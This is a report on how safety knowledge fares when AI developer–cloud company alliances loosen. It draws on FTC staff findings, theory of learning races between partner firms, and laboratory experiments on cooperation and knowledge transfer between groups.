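# What happens to safety knowledge when AI research alliances loosen

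## AI alliances, safety knowledge and the ways partnerships loosen

An alliance is a lasting agreement between independent organisations to share research, technology, staff access or computing power. Unlike in a merger, the partners remain separate companies with separate owners. AI developers enter alliances mostly because training and running a large model takes more computing power than a young company can pay for, and only a few cloud companies, which rent out computing from their own data centres, can supply it. In return, the cloud company gains a very large customer, often a share of the revenue, and a close look at a technology it may want to build.

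An AI alliance may give one partner a close look at the other's safety knowledge, which is what an organisation knows about finding and reducing the dangers of its models, from test questions and review procedures to the working habits of its staff. Alliances loosen when the partners come to need each other less or begin to compete, sometimes while the contract still runs. It is unclear what then happens to the safety knowledge, or how the loosening affects the number of companies building the most capable models.

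Four alliances matter most in late 2026. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2019. Under terms OpenAI announced in April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The two companies remain financially tied. Microsoft made about $10 billion from its OpenAI agreements in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

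Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two such backers. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which is based on the two companies' filings. Google committed $10 billion in April 2026 and may add $30 billion if Anthropic hits performance targets, as Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported. The newest of the four partnerships is between Amazon and OpenAI. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment, $15 billion of it up front, and OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon now backs two competing developers and also builds its own models.

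### What a partner can see

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has produced unusually direct evidence of what passes between such partners. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over agreements and internal documents. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the FTC's technology staff, draws on what the companies supplied up to September 2024. The staff hid names and blacked out passages to protect trade secrets, so many findings refer only to "at least one partnership", and readers usually cannot tell which. The findings are also the staff's rather than the Commission's. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by a fellow commissioner, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

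More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, a category that the staff say includes models, training methods and source code. Some contracts also let the cloud company test or sell that technology. Cloud companies could see how their partners developed, tested and deployed models. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

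At least one partnership also let employees join teams at the other company and spend most of their working time there. One respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Partners used other channels to share weekly revenue trends, customer counts, and forecasts of computing needs. One cloud company likened the forecasts to a "crystal ball". Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards.

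Some cloud companies clearly meant to learn from their partnerships. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another wanted to pick up "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models" faster than it could alone, and a respondent warned that partners could end up "cloning" a developer's research. But an alliance can also replace a partner's own effort, as at one cloud company where executives agreed that paying for generative AI twice made no sense when they had already invested in a developer.

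The FTC staff were studying competition and hardly mention safety. They do mention it once in connection with Microsoft's departure from OpenAI's board, when a company spokesperson promised regular meetings to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". What else partners learned about safety has to be inferred. Developers use the later stages of training, described in that internal document as refining and reinforcing, both to make a model useful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. A partner that learns how to do the first probably learns something about the second. Access to testing processes also suggests that partners gain some safety knowledge. Neither fact establishes that a developer showed its partner the results of its most worrying tests.

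### Four forms of safety knowledge

A developer that wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus needs four things, which are likely to be affected differently when an alliance loosens.

A written test, such as several hundred questions with a marking guide, is codified knowledge, meaning that it is written down well enough for an outsider to use. Files are easy to copy, and the copies remain after the contract ends. Some codified knowledge is available without an alliance. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public document on how its models should behave. Test sets, however, can become less useful. Questions that last year's models failed may be of little use for assessing this year's, and questions that circulate widely can end up in training data, after which a model may score well from memory. An owner therefore has a reason to keep its best tests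 private, and a former partner's old copy may be less useful than the partner expects.

The developer also needs people who can use the test well. An experienced tester can tell when a reworded request would get past a refusal, or when an answer that looks right on paper would fail in a laboratory. This skill and judgement is tacit knowledge, which documents convey only in part. People pick it up by working beside those who have it, so the embedded engineers in the FTC report matter more here than shared documents, and the learning stops when those engineers return to their own company. People with this knowledge can also be scarce. One respondent wrote that "only a few groups in the world" understood the methodology for training large language models. If a skill is that rare, a company can lose most of it when one small team leaves.

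Safety knowledge also includes staff norms. At a careful developer, everybody expects the virus test to run before launch, and an engineer who sees a bad result expects to be able to report it without harming their career. Each person keeps to the norm partly because colleagues do. Someone who moves alone to a company with other habits remembers the norm but no longer works with the people who upheld it. In principle, a group that moves together has a better chance of keeping it up.

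Last, somebody must have the authority to delay a release. This is a power rather than a kind of knowledge, but knowing about a danger changes nothing if nobody can act on it. Company charters, share classes and contracts determine who has this authority. Anthropic, for instance, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with a formal role in governing the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for a stock market listing, concludes that the founders hold lasting control through a special share and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, they would have the final say on a contested delay. An engineer who leaves can describe this arrangement to a new employer but cannot bring it along.

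Alliance contracts can also limit a developer's control over when it releases a model. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. Without that clause, the developer would have more control over timing, which it may use to wait longer or to hurry.

### Four ways an alliance loosens

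The mildest change is the end of exclusivity, when the partners keep working together but one or both may now deal with others. This change favours the spread of safety knowledge most, because existing channels stay open and new ones can appear, though a developer with several partners may show each of them less. Exclusivity can also shift from one partner to another. Microsoft has lost its exclusive licence, while OpenAI (2026) has made Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its product for managing teams of AI agents. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, though it still calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

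A partner may instead build a competing product. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft has built its own frontier models and that its revised contract leaves it free to compete directly with OpenAI. The partners' formal obligations to each other may stay the same, but they have less reason to share, since anything a developer explains to its partner may now improve a rival's model. FTC staff found this worry before the recent contracts, with one cloud company noting that its developer partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's listing documents describe Amazon, Google and Microsoft both as cloud providers connected to its business and as competitors.

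Staff may leave to found a rival, known as a spin-off. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and a group of other former OpenAI researchers left to build a competitor focused on AI safety and business customers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The split happens within one organisation rather than between allies, but it still loosens alliances because cloud companies gain another developer to back and can replace the old one more easily. Of these changes, only a spin-off moves tacit skill and norms in bulk, because the people leave as a group.

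A partnership can also loosen because its contract ends. None of the four main AI alliances has reached this point, so the evidence comes from other industries and from the contracts' terms. If Amazon's cloud partnership with OpenAI terminates, any unpaid part of Amazon's $35 billion second instalment lapses too, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. Technical ties are slow to undo. The FTC staff noted that code changes suggest OpenAI was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began, and software written for one company's chips often needs rewriting for another's. Monitoring and testing tools run on the same infrastructure, so a developer that has to change suppliers quickly would have to move its safety tools along with everything else, with fewer people free to do it.

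### Spread, kept by one, or lost to both

When an alliance loosens, its safety knowledge may spread, so that more organisations can find and reduce a given danger than before. It may also stay with one partner, or both may lose it. Outsiders can easily confuse these outcomes because they mostly see published documents and finished products. Both partners can lose knowledge that depended on their working together. For example, a cloud company sees how thousands of customers use a model, while the developer understands how the model works internally. Together they might recognise a pattern of misuse that each would miss alone, but after they part, each has only its own half of the information.

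| Outcome | Evidence that would show it | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge spreads | An organisation that used to miss a danger now finds it, and its methods trace back to the alliance through dated documents or named staff | It worked out the method independently, or took it from a public source |
| Knowledge stays with one partner | One former partner still catches a type of fault and the other misses it | The other partner never had the knowledge, or catches the fault and does not publish |
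| Knowledge is lost to both | Neither can repeat an old test or explain its result, and faults that joint work once caught now reach users | Both dropped the test because newer models had outgrown it |

All of this evidence requires a record from before the split. Without one, a company that never learned from its partner looks the same as one that learned and forgot. A lack of public communication is weak evidence that companies shared nothing, because the FTC found that they exchanged a lot in private. Similar policy documents show only that wording has spread. If a company held back a launch after a bad test result, that would be much stronger evidence of its norms and its authority to delay.

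A single separation can affect different parts of safety knowledge differently. Both partners may keep the test file, while only the one that employs the testers keeps the skill of using it and neither keeps the habit of acting on the result.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

"Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time. In this report, a frontier developer is one that trains its own models and whose best released model is no more than about six months behind the strongest public one. A company that only customises or resells a partner's model does not qualify, and unreleased models do not count, however strong they are. Whether Microsoft's own models qualify depends on how far they trail the strongest public model.

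The six-month limit is a convention, and changing it changes how many developers count as frontier developers. Suppose six developers, including the leader, are 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 14 months behind the leader. A three-month limit gives two frontier developers, a six-month limit three, and a one-year limit five. The choice of benchmark also matters, since a company can be level with the leader in programming and well behind in biology. The count can also fall without any company getting worse, if the leader releases a much stronger model and the others are then further behind.

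The right limit depends on the worry. New dangers appear first in the strongest models, so a short limit covers the companies that must recognise a danger before anyone has described it. A longer limit also covers companies that will have equally strong models within the year. By then, they could be using tests and methods developed elsewhere, if these have reached them.

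## Theory: learning races between partners

In the 1980s, when many Western manufacturers were making products jointly with Japanese companies, management scholars began to worry about partners who learn from each other and then compete. *Collaborate with your competitors* (Hamel, Prahalad and Doz, 1989) presented the subject to business readers, and Hamel published an academic study of nine international alliances in 1991. He treated an alliance as partly a contest, which scholars now call a learning race. Each partner tries to be the first to learn what it wants from the other, and the one that succeeds needs the alliance less.

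### Why one partner learns more than the other

Hamel argues that how much a company learns from an alliance depends on its intent to learn, its partner's transparency and its own receptivity. *Determinants of inter-partner learning*, a thesis on an alliance in professional sport, defines transparency as willingness to share knowledge and receptivity as capacity to learn. Intent varies because some companies join an alliance to acquire a skill and others to avoid developing it. The cloud company that saw its AI partnership as a "bridge" to its own model wanted to acquire the skill. Embedding engineers in a partner's teams requires transparency from that partner, but a cloud company without researchers who have trained models would probably learn little from the arrangement, however much it was shown.

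Later writers concluded from this that a company should absorb as much as possible and reveal as little as possible. But if both partners do this, neither has much to absorb. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998) argues that a company that behaves as a good partner invites the other to exploit it, while exploitation shrinks the joint knowledge that both came for. How an alliance turns out therefore depends on how both partners behave. A company that is open but learns little may stay allied for years with one that absorbs a lot and hides its own work, though only the second comes out stronger.

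### Private and common benefits

Hamel's account explains who learns faster but not why the faster learner would leave. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, answered that question with a model of two kinds of gain. Common benefits go to all partners when they apply what they have learned in the business the alliance covers. Private benefits go to one partner alone when it picks up the other's skills and uses them in business outside the alliance. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010), in *The Role of Incentives and Communication in Strategic Alliances*, describe this as the difference between "giving" and "taking".

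The balance between private and common gains depends on what Khanna and colleagues call relative scope, the share of a firm's markets that the alliance covers. For example, an alliance to sell a developer's AI models might cover 90% of the markets of the developer, which sells little else, but 10% of those of a cloud company that also sells storage, databases and office software. The developer has few other places to use what it learns, so most of its gains are common. The cloud company can use what it learns about AI in all its other products, so it has much more to gain privately. The partners may therefore behave quite differently, even if they put in equal effort at the start.

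If all benefits are common, the partners have no reason to race. Kapmeier's *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances*, which restates the model, explains that they act like a single firm. They spend steadily until the project reaches its first milestone and then spend more, because success is closer and the project is worth more to them.

Private benefits change this because a firm can collect them as soon as it has finished its own learning, while the common benefits come only after both firms have finished. A firm with large private benefits therefore gains by learning quickly, and it assigns many people to the work early. When it has learned enough, it weighs the common benefits still to come against the cost of waiting for its partner. Khanna and colleagues conclude that competition inside an alliance is most severe when a firm's ratio of private to common benefits is high.

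An example with invented figures shows when the partner that finishes learning first stays in the alliance. A cloud company and a developer plan a joint AI service. The cloud company must learn to train models, and the developer must learn to run them for millions of users. The service can launch only when both have finished, and it will be worth $60 million to each. The cloud company finishes first, while the developer needs another six months.

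Waiting costs the cloud company $2 million a month in salaries for the engineers it keeps in the alliance. It also loses what those engineers could have earned by using their new skills on its own products. If that is $4 million a month, six months of waiting costs 6 × (2 + 4) = $36 million. This is less than the $60 million it expects from the service, so it stays. If the engineers could earn $10 million a month on those products, waiting costs 6 × (2 + 10) = $72 million, so it leaves.

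| What the cloud company could earn alone | Developer needs six more months | Developer needs three more months |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million a month | Waiting costs $36 million: it stays | Waiting costs $18 million: it stays |
| $10 million a month | Waiting costs $72 million: it leaves | Waiting costs $36 million: it stays |

The same figures show why private benefits produce a race. With $4 million a month at stake, the cloud company gains nothing by finishing earlier, since it would only wait longer. It has good reason to teach the developer, because it gains $6 million for every month by which it speeds the developer up. With $10 million a month at stake and no intention of waiting, the cloud company gains another $10 million for every month it saves on its own learning, and nothing from the developer's progress. If the developer foresees this, it has to hurry too. The cloud company would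 wait up to five months, so the developer can save the joint service by finishing just over a month sooner, and it would be worth spending almost $60 million to do so.

A firm that has finished learning may withdraw gradually rather than announce that it is leaving. Kapmeier's *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* simulates this in a loop labelled "When we know enough for ourselves we don't tell them anything anymore". Scientists at the firm that has learned enough become less open, their counterparts quickly notice and do the same, and then managers lose trust and withdraw staff. Kapmeier recalls an alliance in which an Indian firm pulled out a large part of its resources, its American partner withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended shortly afterwards.

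However, falling staff numbers are weak evidence of a race. In Kapmeier's simulation of two firms with only common goals, both start withdrawing scientists around week 17, when the work is about 60% done, and they reach their target of 15 patents each around week 30. In the bad ending, by contrast, openness falls while joint work remains unfinished.

Partners can also change the mix of benefits by deciding what the alliance covers. Khanna argues in *The Scope of Alliances* that this is among the most important decisions an alliance's managers make. If the cloud company in the example brought its office software into the alliance, some of its private gains would become common ones. Loosening can do the reverse, because when an agreement stops covering a product, what a partner learned while working on it becomes useful mainly outside the alliance. *Structural Choices at Alliance Formation*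 (2026) still uses this framework and traces differences in private benefits to knowledge that spills over more to one partner than to the other.

Partners may not share even when the common benefits are large, because each partner's contribution benefits it only if the other contributes too. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game, which they then tested with volunteers. If both partners cooperate, each earns 170, and if neither does, each earns 110. If only one cooperates, it earns 100 and the other earns 120. Each partner therefore does best by matching the other's choice. With these payoffs, a partner should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than one-sixth likely to cooperate.

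In the unequal version of the game, one partner earns 270 when both cooperate and the other earns only 80. The first should cooperate if it sees at least a one-in-twelve chance that its partner will. The second has little to gain, so it should cooperate only if it thinks that chance is better than one in two. An alliance that is very valuable to one side can therefore fail because the other side has modest doubts.

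### Learning and bargaining power

A partner that could leave an alliance can instead stay and use what it has learned to ask for better terms. Inkpen and Beamish built their theory on this in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (1997). A joint venture is a separate business that two companies own together. Typically, a foreign company brings technology and a local one brings knowledge of the country. Once the foreign company knows the country well enough, it depends less on its partner, and the original bargain no longer suits it. Inkpen and Beamish argue that such shifts in bargaining power make joint ventures unstable. By instability they mean a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them finds unplanned and premature, so a venture that closes on schedule does not count.

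Nypro, a plastics manufacturer, foresaw this problem when it was developing moulds for disposable contact lenses with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson. *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) describes how Nypro's senior managers opposed closer integration of the two engineering teams. Nypro held much of its technology as trade secrets rather than patents, and Vistakon's engineers could have taken those secrets to a competing moulder. Vistakon was also free to develop other ways of making lenses. Even if the project succeeded, Vistakon would understand Nypro's process well enough to bargain down Nypro's prices in later contracts. The companies kept working together, but they shared less knowledge than the project could have used.

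An AI developer has similar reasons for caution, since its training methods are also largely trade secrets. Even if its partner never launches a competing model, the partner may win a larger share of revenue or a longer licence because it credibly could. Renegotiated terms may therefore be a sign that a partner has learned a lot, though they can also result from a change in which side needs the other's money.

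### Do partners really race?

In *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, Inkpen (2000) argued that Khanna and colleagues' reliance on simple economic models left their framework "somewhat disconnected from the process of alliance management". The numerical example above illustrates his concern. It assumes that the cloud company knows how many months its partner needs and what its own engineers could earn elsewhere, but managers of a real alliance know neither precisely and may disagree about what they came to learn. Khanna and colleagues accepted that firms might depart from the theoretically best behaviour. Their model is better for identifying what to look for, such as large opportunities outside the alliance, than for predicting the month a partner will leave.

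Inkpen went further in 2002, calling the race to learn "largely unrealistic" because it was unclear why a likely loser would enter it. An AI developer might plausibly enter anyway, accepting that it is teaching a future rival, because it can't otherwise pay for the computing power it needs now. It may also expect to stay ahead by learning new things faster than its partner can pick up the old ones.

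Another objection is that most partners never wanted to learn the skill. Robert Grant and Charles Baden-Fuller argued in 2004 that companies often use alliances to gain access to knowledge rather than to acquire it, because each can then remain a specialist. The cloud executives who saw no point in paying for generative AI twice were thinking this way. Arora and colleagues also cite several studies in which few firms appeared to intend a race, even where learning was an important goal. If a company wanted only access to its partner's knowledge, it keeps little of that knowledge when the alliance loosens and access ends, while the partner still has it.

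Arora and colleagues offer the most developed reply to the racing view. They ask when both firms will agree to share knowledge in the first place, given that neither can bind itself to stay afterwards. Call the value of the joint project V and the total cost of sharing I. After sharing, one firm could earn f on its own and the other could earn a. If they stay together, each receives what it could earn alone plus half of whatever the joint project adds, minus half the cost of sharing. Both gain from sharing only if

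V − I ≥ |f − a|

Both firms will agree to share only if the project's net value is at least as large as the gap between what each would earn alone after sharing. Suppose the joint project is worth $100 million and sharing costs $20 million. After sharing, the cloud company could earn $70 million alone, while the developer, facing a new competitor, would lose $20 million. The net value is $80 million and the gap is $90 million, so the condition fails. The developer would end up $5 million worse off than if it had never shared, so it refuses, and the firms forgo the project's $80 million net value.

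The cloud company can fix this by visibly limiting what it learns from the alliance. If it could then earn only $50 million alone, the gap falls to $70 million. The developer now gains $5 million by sharing, so it agrees, and the cloud company gains $75 million that it would have missed by following the advice to race. Arora and colleagues find that full racing makes sense when the gap is small enough for the weaker firm to share anyway. When the gap is moderately larger, the stronger firm does best by restraining itself. When even restraint cannot narrow the gap enough, neither firm shares.

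Some large firms appear to restrain themselves. Toyota separated the consultants who help its suppliers improve from the purchasing staff who negotiate prices, so that a supplier could reveal its methods without expecting a demand for a discount. Intel kept a laboratory that worked with makers of complementary products apart from the divisions that might compete with them, and the laboratory's head said the separation had to be "observable from the outside". Cisco's head of alliances recommended internal firewalls in some cases to keep a partner's confidential information away from teams developing similar technology. These examples fit the theory but do not test it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a firewall may only delay those teams' access to the information, since Cisco could remove it once an alliance had ended.

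Contracts are a poor substitute in this model because a court cannot easily tell whether a firm has shared what it knows. A firm could accept payment for sharing and then withhold its knowledge. A fee for ending the alliance early has a similar flaw, because the weaker firm might share nothing, let the alliance collapse and collect the fee.

The theory also covers a company with two partners, as Amazon has in Anthropic and OpenAI. Similarity between the partners has two opposite effects on sharing. If OpenAI could help Amazon finish what Anthropic had started, Anthropic would be easier to replace and so have less reason to share. But if the two developers know much the same things, Amazon would gain less by taking the knowledge of both and leaving than it would with two unrelated partners, which makes sharing safer for them. The two effects have equal weight in the model, so the net effect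 depends on which kind of similarity is greater. Outsiders do not know which is greater for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the theory predicts for safety knowledge

None of these scholars wrote about AI safety, so what follows is inferred from their models. Safety knowledge can bring both common and private benefits, and the theory's predictions depend on which are larger.

A serious accident at one developer can hurt all of them. If a model helped somebody carry out an attack, governments might restrict every company's models and customers might lose trust in the whole industry. Each developer therefore benefits when another, including a former partner, avoids an accident. This benefit does not depend on the alliance, and it may grow when the alliance loosens, because a cloud company that starts training its own models adds more danger than one that only resells its partner's. The theory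 therefore predicts that partners will keep sharing knowledge that mainly prevents such accidents, and that they will have little reason to race for it.

Developers may still produce too little safety knowledge. Suppose a new test costs $8 million to build and is worth $5 million to each of four developers. It is worth $20 million to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. Zhang, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Building Alliances for Corporate Social Responsibility*, study the same problem in industry groups that depend on voluntary contributions, where companies can free-ride on others' efforts. An alliance can solve it by having two partners split the cost. If they stop splitting costs when the alliance loosens, they may keep every existing test but not build the next one.

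Other safety knowledge is most valuable to a company that keeps it to itself. A test of whether a model could help an amateur make a virus also measures how much biology the model knows, and the prompting methods that bring out dangerous abilities can bring out useful ones. Safety also helps sell models, since a bank will pay more for one that outsiders cannot trick into revealing customer data. The theory predicts that, as with any valuable skill, the owner will become less open once its partner starts to compete, and a partner that wants the knowledge will try to get it early, while the alliance still gives it access. After the split, the partner keeps what it has already learned, and the rest stays with the original owner.

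Much safety knowledge brings both kinds of benefit, so the decision to share depends on which is larger. Suppose an accident at a former partner would cost a developer $500 million in lost sales and stricter rules, and sharing a method would lower the chance of that accident by two percentage points. Sharing is worth $10 million to the developer. If the method would also help the former partner take $6 million of the developer's business, the developer should share it. If the partner would take $15 million, the developer should not, even though the public might be much better off if it did.

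The weakest assumption in this reasoning is that an accident hurts everybody. Customers might instead blame the company responsible and move to its competitors, who could then benefit from the accident. This is probably true of small failures, such as a chatbot giving one customer bad advice, but probably not of catastrophes. If so, former partners should be most willing to help each other with the gravest dangers, although tests for those dangers may also reveal the most about what a model can do.

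A developer can sometimes separate the two benefits. It can warn a former partner that a certain kind of request gets past refusals without explaining how it trained its own model to resist. So after an alliance loosens, warnings and general findings should spread more readily than detailed methods or results from unreleased models. A partner could also copy Toyota and share sensitive results with its safety staff but not with the people who train its models. That would be hard to arrange at a company where the same researchers do both jobs, and even harder to demonstrate to the developer.

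Safety knowledge also goes out of date faster than knowledge of lens-making. In these models, a partner that finishes learning can leave with what it needs. But a partner that has learned only how to run existing safety tests still depends on whoever writes the new ones. It has finished learning only when its own staff can work out what to test next.

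## Laboratory experiments on sharing and on carrying knowledge between groups

The theory of learning races is hard to test on real companies because outsiders rarely know what each partner stands to gain, and companies that expect to get along choose each other. In a laboratory, researchers can set the gains and assign partners at random. The experiments relevant to loosening alliances did not involve AI or safety, so applying them to either requires some inference.

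### Cooperation in a five-firm alliance

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 405 business students, most of them taking MBAs, and had each manage one firm in an alliance of five, making 81 alliances. Every round, each firm received 20 units of knowledge. It earned $1,000 in game money for each unit it kept, but it could give units to a common pool or take units out. The pool began at 100 units. If it held at least 150 at the end of the round, every firm received a bonus, including any that had given nothing. A third of the pool then expired, so a pool of 150 started the next round at 100.

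The firms could easily reach the target if each gave 10 units. With a bonus of $35,000, a firm that gave its share earned $45,000 in the round. If it held back while the others gave theirs, the pool stopped at 140, nobody received a bonus and the firm earned $20,000. A firm could also raid the pool and gain at most $150,000. But the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so a firm could expect about five rounds of bonuses, worth at least $175,000, if the alliance kept succeeding.

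The researchers varied the bonus, which stood for the common benefits of the alliance. In some alliances it was $4,000 or $5,000 per firm, so the five firms would have had to give up $50,000 to gain a total of $23,000. In others it was $35,000 or $40,000, for a total of $190,000. In the mixed alliances, three firms had high bonuses and two had bonuses of $5,000. Those two firms had little reason to protect the pool, since they could gain $150,000 by emptying it and lose just $10,000 in bonuses. Some alliances could also use a chat box to address everyone or send private messages. All the alliances played 11 rounds.

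| Bonuses | Rounds in which the alliance succeeded, without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Low for all five firms | 0% | Not tested |
| High for all five firms | 27% | 59% |
| High for three firms, low for two | 10% | 22% |

Large common benefits were therefore necessary but not nearly enough. Even when all five firms stood to gain a lot, alliances without chat missed the target in almost three-quarters of rounds. Those that failed at the start seldom recovered. With chat, success became more common as the game went on, partly because firms could explain themselves. One player who had made a mistake promised the others extra units "to win back your trust", and another asked them all to give 10 units every time.

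An AI alliance that loosens could lose both advantages. If one partner starts to compete, the alliance's common benefits shrink, as in the mixed alliances, and if the companies also stop holding joint meetings, they lose their means of clearing up misunderstandings. In the experiment, alliances with neither advantage succeeded about a sixth as often as those with both, but no alliance had chat and then lost it. Companies that have worked together for years might keep cooperating out of habit, or old grievances might make things worse.

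A safety researcher who joins a former partner could restore some of the lost communication, because they know people at both companies and understand what each means by a warning. But the players used chat largely to agree on what each firm would contribute, and a new employee who is bound by confidentiality and cannot commit either company to anything can do much less. The researchers also did not test chat with low bonuses, so there is no evidence here that talking helps when the partners have little to gain.

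The use of students probably limits the findings less than the design of the game does. The 60 executive MBA students, who were about 40 years old on average and had at least seven years' work experience, did not differ significantly from the other participants. But players were anonymous, had no contracts, and could not choose their partners or credibly threaten them. Real companies don't face these restrictions, so they may cooperate more than the players did, but they also have far more money at stake.

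### Learning a new team's language

A researcher who changes companies must first be able to understand their new colleagues. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) studied this by letting pairs of students develop a private working language and then merging the pairs. A person who joins an unfamiliar team is in much the same position after a merger as after a split.

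Both members of a pair had the same 16 photographs of offices. The experimenter pointed out eight of them, in order, to the "manager", who had to describe them so that the "employee" could pick them out. They swapped roles each round, and each earned up to $1 a round, but less the longer they took. At first the descriptions were long. One pair described the people in a picture, where they sat, what they wore and the charts on their computers, but after several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 seconds in the twentieth.

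Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs in 11 sessions, so that one manager had to describe the pictures to their old employee and a newcomer from the other pair at the same time. The average time rose from 52 seconds just before the merger to 130 in the first round after it. Newcomers took 146 seconds in that round, but the old employees, who already knew the manager's language, also slowed to 114. The average was 111 seconds over the first five rounds and 61 over the next five, still slower than before the merger. Group size does not explain the slowdown, because three-person groups that started together learned as fast as the pairs had.

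The merged firm did save money by employing three people rather than four. With that saving, it needed to average 69 seconds to match the old firms, which it did from the sixth round on. So the loss from merging was large but temporary.

Participants underestimated how long the merged firm would take, although they had seen the complete records of both pairs before the merger. Their average prediction was 69 seconds and the actual average was 86, with 33 of 43 people too optimistic. They then blamed each other. In one session a newcomer tried to confirm a picture by asking about a cupboard, and the irritated manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" Newcomers rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. The old employees accepted that the newcomer had a harder job but still rated the newcomer as less able than the manager.

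A safety researcher who changes companies could easily meet the same problem. One company might call a test result "high risk" to mean that the release must stop, while another might mean that somebody should take another look. The new employer should expect the researcher to slow the team down for a while, and a manager who judges them on their first few weeks may mistake a difference in language for a lack of skill. This phase lasted a few rounds of one simple task in the experiment. It could last much longer in a company, where people have thousands of such terms and may not notice that they disagree about one until a release depends on it.

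The same difficulty affects an alliance's records, which can look codified but depend partly on tacit knowledge. If engineers from two companies have logged a dangerous behaviour under a nickname, both companies may keep the log after they part, but it will be of little use once the people who remember what the nickname meant have left.

Weber and Camerer mention a management consultant's remedy, which is to give both groups a new task so that neither can rely on its old habits. They did not try this in their experiment. A team with a newcomer from the other company could apply it by writing a test for a danger that neither company has examined before.

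### The team left behind

When a researcher leaves, how much their old team suffers may depend on how its members communicate. In one experiment, 109 groups of four people each solved two problems. In some groups everyone could talk to everyone, while in others, called hub-and-spoke groups, all communication went through one person. When membership was stable, the fully connected groups did better because members had more direct ways to learn who knew what. When a newcomer replaced a member, the hub-and-spoke groups did better because it was clearer how they coordinated their work.

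Many safety teams probably resemble the fully connected groups, with a few colleagues who ask each other for help and keep little track of who does what. Such a team may work very well until a rival hires one of its members. If one person coordinates the testing, a replacement can learn their role sooner, but this helps little if the coordinator leaves. Companies that expect to lose staff as an alliance loosens therefore have a reason to clarify roles beforehand, even if that slows the team a little for now.

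### When a group adopts a newcomer's practice

Once colleagues understand the newcomer, they still have to decide whether to do things the newcomer's way. Kane, Argote and Levine (2005), in *Knowledge transfer between groups via personnel rotation*, studied that decision using assembly lines that made paper boats. The description here of their design and results is based on a blog summary, *Describe Kane et al (2005) and maybe Levine & Choi (2009)* (2014).

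Two groups came to each session. The researchers taught some groups to make a boat in seven folds and others in 12. The seven-fold routine included one awkward fold, which the middle person on the line made, but it was much more efficient overall. After the groups had practised, the middle members swapped places. A newcomer might therefore bring a better routine than the group's own, a worse one or the same one.

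The researchers also varied whether the two groups felt they belonged together. In the shared-identity condition, both groups had the same name, their members sat mixed together during training, and everyone earned more if both groups did well. In the other condition, the groups had different names and sat apart, and each group's reward did not depend on the other's performance.

Groups that shared an identity with a newcomer adopted the newcomer's better, faster routine for making boats about 70% of the time, compared with about 25% for groups that did not. Almost no group adopted a worse routine, whatever its relationship with the newcomer. This suggests that shared identity made people consider the newcomer's method on its merits. According to Kane's own page on *knowledge transfer*, psychologists had mostly expected people to blindly adopt the opinions of their own group.

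The benefits for output were less clear. All groups produced more boats over time, and a better routine brought a larger improvement only where the groups shared an identity. Changing routine also takes time, which may have offset some of the gain. The experiment could not show whether newcomers without a shared identity failed to persuade the group or kept quiet. A company would need to get the team to listen in the first case and ask the newcomer to speak up in the second.

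It is also unclear which part of the shared identity mattered, because the researchers changed names, seating and rewards together. If rewards mattered most, a feeling of common purpose among safety researchers at rival companies would not help much. When an alliance loosens, an engineer on loan from a partner still works for another company, and once the two companies compete, their rewards may conflict. A researcher who leaves one partner for a permanent job at the other gets the new employer's name, desk and pay, and so should be closer to the shared-identity condition, unless colleagues still treat them as an outsider.

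A later experiment suggests that identity matters particularly for safety practices. In *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, Kane (2010) again moved a member who knew a production routine from one group to another, but varied how easily people could see the routine's merits. When the merits were hidden, groups that shared an identity were more likely to adopt the routine than groups that did not, but identity made less difference when the merits were easy to see.

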